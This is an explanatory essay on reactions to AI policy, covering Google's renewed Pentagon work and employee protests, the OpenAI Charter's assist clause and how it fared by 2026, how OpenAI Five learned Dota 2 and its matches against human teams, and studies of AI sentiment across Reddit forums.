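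The available evidence gives conflicting clues about the views of Reddit's young, male and well-educated audience. Only 40 per cent of Americans under 38 rated each AI problem as very important, compared with 85 per cent of those over 73. People with computer science or engineering degrees were also less concerned than others. These findings would suggest that Reddit users were less concerned too, but employees of a technology company, including senior engineers, organised against Maven. In the Brookings poll, men were more likely than women to support military AI if adversaries were developing it (51 against 39 per cent), but people aged 18 to 34 were less likely to support it than older people.

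### Google's return to military work

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles on 4 February 2025, according to TechRadar's *Human lives are already being lost*. In April 2026 news emerged that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". According to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026), more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work because staff could not know how the military used the technology. In 2018 Google defended Maven partly by pointing out that it covered only unclassified images.

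The agreement states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), experts said this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful.

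Employees also had less leverage than in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so Google no longer stood out. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk". Layoffs had weakened technology workers' position generally. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. By early May about 1,000 people had signed the new letter, roughly a quarter of the number who signed the Maven petition, and Google had told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

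## The OpenAI Charter and OpenAI Five: what specialists wrote

Reddit users discussed the OpenAI Charter in a thread on r/MachineLearning. *Timeline of OpenAI*, a public chronology of the company, lists that thread along with others on Hacker News and on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a regular subject. The timeline links to the r/MachineLearning thread but doesn't describe it, so what people wrote there remains unknown. The traceable reactions to the Charter and OpenAI Five come from other forums, blogs and the press.

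### What the Charter promised

OpenAI described the Charter as a strategy it had refined over two years, with comments from people inside and outside the company. Its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it would count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this. The commitments came under four headings:

- **Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI would use any influence it had over AGI for everyone's benefit and avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power".
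- **Long-term safety.** It would do the research needed to make AGI safe and encourage other developers to adopt it.
- **Technical leadership.** It would stay at the cutting edge of AI, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough.
- **Cooperation.** It would work with other research and policy institutions. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published, while sharing work on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

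The charter's most unusual promise, in its section on long-term safety, was that OpenAI would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

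The clause eased a tension in the Charter. A company that fears a race but insists on staying at the front gives its competitors a reason to hurry. Under the clause, OpenAI would compete until a responsible rival was about to win, then stop competing and help that rival.

But the Charter didn't specify who would decide whether a rival was value-aligned, or how anyone would estimate its chances of success. The two-year figure was an example, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. The clause also works better when one company is clearly ahead than when the race is close. If two companies each expect to build AGI within two years, each can deny that the other will get there first.

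OpenAI did give the Charter some weight. According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial company before the restructuring put the mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the assist clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

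### How people received it in 2018

The Charter appeared two months before Google's AI principles and, unlike them, did not follow a staff revolt. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), published the day after the Charter's release, was favourable. It praised OpenAI's non-profit status, on the grounds that the company would not have to please shareholders, and agreed that developers would need strong guidelines. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, told the site that there was little precedent for an organisation trying to make the long-term effects of AI go well.

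The Next Web overstated the assist clause, reporting that OpenAI would discontinue its research if another company seemed close to AGI. The Charter promised only to stop competing with the other company and help it. The article also switched from "AGI" to "sentient AI", although the Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, not sentience.

Early comments on AI safety forums were positive but cautious. One person found the Charter encouraging because OpenAI's goals had seemed dubious or confusing a few years earlier. This commenter thought the principles looked reasonable but didn't know the company well enough to judge whether it would follow them. Another thought the Charter was very good news and sincere rather than an attempt to appease critics, but wondered if that was naive because they had seen nobody else on the forum mention it. If that impression was right, the Charter drew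 little attention even among the people most likely to care.

The earlier confusion began with OpenAI's launch in 2015. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, said then that its work would be freely available to everyone. Elon Musk argued that getting AI to as many people as possible was the best defence against misuse. By January 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, was describing openness as a tactic that could change if the mission required it. The Charter's sentence about publishing less made that position official.

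### The assist clause in 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the goal was to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible, which is closer to the language of 2015 than to the Charter. Euronews (2026) reported that he had recently compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people behave strangely, and had concluded that nobody should have the ring.

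The new principles don't include the assist clause. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. It doesn't specify what would trigger this collaboration, and it doesn't commit to giving up its own project.

Euronews reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. *Their principles*, a critical commentary, called the clause the most distinctive thing in the 2018 document and declared it "gone". It also correctly counted twelve mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in the new text. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the clause in it. That month OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five principles. The company had therefore left the promise out of its current principles without withdrawing it.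 Altman promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, yet *Our principles* does not explain the omission.

A separate AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft appeared to end on 27 April. Willison (2026) explained that it would have cancelled Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived.

By then, one could reasonably argue that the assist clause should already have taken effect. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own, which is very close to the concern stated in the Charter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote that his company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". If Anthropic had a better-than-even chance of building AGI by 2028, the Charter's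 example condition was met.

OpenAI could reply that its own chances were at least as good, so no rival was about to get there first. It could also deny that any rival was safety-conscious enough to qualify, and the statement in Coxon's post that "neither company is acting responsibly" would support this.

In practice OpenAI pursued an agreement for everyone to hold back. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reported that Altman told Fortune in September that AI companies needed to set aside egos and competition, and hinted at a coordinated plan. Three days later OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, noted that the companies' worries about competition law had made many people suspicious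 of their motives.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman wanted the labs to agree on those limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability. Under the Charter, OpenAI would have stopped competing to help a rival finish, whereas this proposal would let every company keep competing under the same limits.

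### How OpenAI Five learned to play

OpenAI announced OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, eleven weeks after the Charter. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. Fog hides the parts of the map that a team's own units can't see. A typical game lasts 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions per game, whereas a chess game usually ends within 40 moves.

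The networks learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They started with random settings and never saw a human game. According to OpenAI, they played 180 years' worth of Dota against themselves every day, using 256 graphics processors and 128,000 ordinary processor cores. In a fifth of the games they played older versions of themselves, which kept them from settling into a narrow set of tactics. In the first games the heroes wandered aimlessly, but after several days they were using basic human strategies.

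Rewards came mostly from things that players themselves track, such as wealth, kills and deaths. Later rewards counted for less, with a reward *t* decisions in the future weighted by γ^*t*, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.998, the weight halves after about 346 decisions, or 46 seconds at 7.5 decisions a second. During training OpenAI raised γ to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life to about five minutes. Training could then favor giving up quick gains for a better position later.

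A setting called "team spirit", written here as τ, controlled how far each hero played for the team:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

If one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, that hero keeps all 10 at τ = 0, while each of the five receives 2 at τ = 1. OpenAI raised τ from 0 to 1 over the course of training.

OpenAI's engineers wrote the program's rules for buying items and choosing skills by hand instead of having it learn them. The June version also played a limited form of the game, with five heroes out of more than 100. It left out wards, which reveal hidden parts of the map, and Roshan, a powerful monster that teams compete to kill. OpenAI acknowledged that both were central to professional play.

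### The matches

| Date | Opponents | Result for OpenAI Five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2018 | An amateur team and a semi-professional team | Won two of the first three games against each |
| 5 August 2018 | Five players from the top 0.05 per cent, four with professional experience | Won two games, lost one |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, a professional team | Lost in about 51 minutes |
| 23 August 2018 | A team of Chinese star players | Lost in 45 minutes |
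| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | Won both games |

For the August benchmark, OpenAI added wards, raised the number of heroes to 18 and let OpenAI Five choose its own line-up. OpenAI (2018) explained that the program estimated its chance of winning for each of about 11 million match-ups and searched for the best choices. Before the first game it estimated its chance at 95 per cent, while human observers thought the line-ups were about even, and it won in under 22 minutes. In the third game the audience deliberately gave it a bad line-up. It estimated its chance at 2.9 per cent and lost.

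The figure of 11 million shows how much the restrictions simplified the game. With 18 heroes, the number of ways to pick two teams of five is

C(18,5) × C(13,5) = 8,568 × 1,287 ≈ 11 million,

where C(*n*,5) is the number of ways to choose five heroes from *n*. With 100 heroes it would be about 4.4 quadrillion, far too many to check one by one.

The two defeats at The International are hard to interpret because several things changed at once. The opponents were much stronger, and a third party chose the line-ups. OpenAI had also removed a rule that gave each hero an invulnerable courier to deliver items. These couriers had kept the heroes supplied with healing, so they could attack without retreating. The program had trained for only six days with the normal single courier. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) said the company didn't believe this change had caused the losses, but reported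 no test of it. Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players* (2018) said it was perhaps unfair to compare the August matches, given how often the rules changed.

OpenAI (2019) attributed the victory over OG to training the program with eight times as much computation as the version that played at The International. By then the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota. It beat the older version 99.9 per cent of the time, though on an updated edition of the game that the older version had not trained on. It still played with only 17 heroes, because when OpenAI tried up to 25, the program learned the new ones too slowly.

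### Fast reactions or good strategy

The June version reacted in 80 milliseconds on average, faster than a person can. It also received positions, health and inventories directly as numbers, while human players have to look for them. Players who lost to the August version noticed similar advantages. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, MoonMeander recalled being about to kill a hero when a healing item arrived at the right frame and the hero used it instantly. "No way a human could have done that," he said. Fogged was struck by how the program "would just instantly know" when it was stronger, and attack.

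Fogged's remark can support either side of the argument. Knowing when to attack is a strategic judgement that human teams often get wrong, but it is much easier with exact figures for everything in view. The program's teamwork can also support either side. Blitz, a professional commentator who played against the program, said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". The five networks had no communication channel, but a blogger on reinforcement learning pointed out that each had access to its teammates' positions, health and spells at every moment and could work out what they had just done, while human teammates have to tell each other these things.

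The program's mistakes suggest that it relied partly on its speed. It placed wards in useless spots and coped badly with invisible opponents. In one game a player blocked its hero's path, and the hero just stood there. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players*, the program was good at getting kills at The International but went after weak heroes who were worth little gold, and both human teams spent time trapping its heroes.

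Still, fast reactions can't fully explain the program's success. It lost those two games despite them, and OpenAI credited the later victory to further training. The program also tended to give up the safer part of its own side of the map to take control of the enemy's, a strategy that professionals had adopted only in the previous few years. Blitz said he had needed eight years of play to learn this. On this evidence, OpenAI Five had learned real strategy for a reduced version of Dota 2, and its speed and perfect information made that strategy more effective.

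It is less clear how well the strategy would have held up against opponents who had practised against the program. After OG lost, one of its players said the team would start winning reliably if it could play 50 games against OpenAI Five. The reinforcement-learning blogger didn't think the result was a fluke, because the program had also beaten three other professional teams in private. He was more disappointed by the small number of heroes, which limited what people could learn from the program's play.

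### Whether anyone saw a risk

Most of these writers treated the matches as evidence about how fast AI was advancing, and few drew conclusions about danger. OpenAI had expected planning over such long periods to require fundamentally new methods, but an existing method worked once the company used enough computing power. The blogger had previously given hardware and software equal credit for progress in AI, and after the June announcement he shifted to about 60–40 in favour of hardware.

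Commenters discussing the announcement on an AI safety forum came closer to the subject of risk. One, a beginner in machine learning, had expected a five-player version to take another three to five years. He thought that a program able to learn many kinds of game might amount to AGI, and said he would panic if one appeared within two years. Someone replied that such a program would need hundreds of years of practice at each game, and that the same methods had achieved little in robotics mainly because that much practice is impossible to collect in the physical world. Another commenter, a strong amateur player, found the result more surprising than computers beating people at Go, but thought the restrictions removed much of Dota 2's long-term planning.

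The players and the gaming press hardly raised the issue. The audience in August cheered for the program at first but later turned against it. PC Gamer joked about robot overlords. MoonMeander, one of the players, wanted to use the program as a training partner.

### Why one forum can't speak for another

The people in these discussions were AI specialists, safety enthusiasts or Dota players, and there is good evidence that attitudes to AI differ between forums even within Reddit. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* collected 33,912 comments about AI from 388 subreddits between November 2022 and June 2023, and used ChatGPT to label each one as positive, neutral or negative. Negative comments outnumbered positive ones in r/technology and r/Futurology, while positive comments were more common than negative ones in r/singularity and r/OpenAI. The labels scored 0.7 out of 1 when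 the researchers checked 200 comments by hand, so small differences between forums may not be real.

The researchers also concluded that technical subreddits were more polarised than general ones. They classed seven of the ten busiest subreddits as technical and used software to count emotional words in the 18,764 comments from all ten. The technical subreddits scored higher for both positive and negative emotion, though the difference in positive emotion was only marginally significant. These scores are weak evidence of polarisation, because a forum whose members all agreed with each other in strong language would get the same result. The grouping is also debatable, since it put r/Futurology among the non-technical forums.

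Comparing individual subreddits is more useful here. r/slatestarcodex, a forum for readers of a blog popular with people who worry about AI risk, supplied 665 of the comments, written by 275 people. r/singularity supplied ten times as many. Negative comments outnumbered positive ones in r/slatestarcodex but not in r/singularity.
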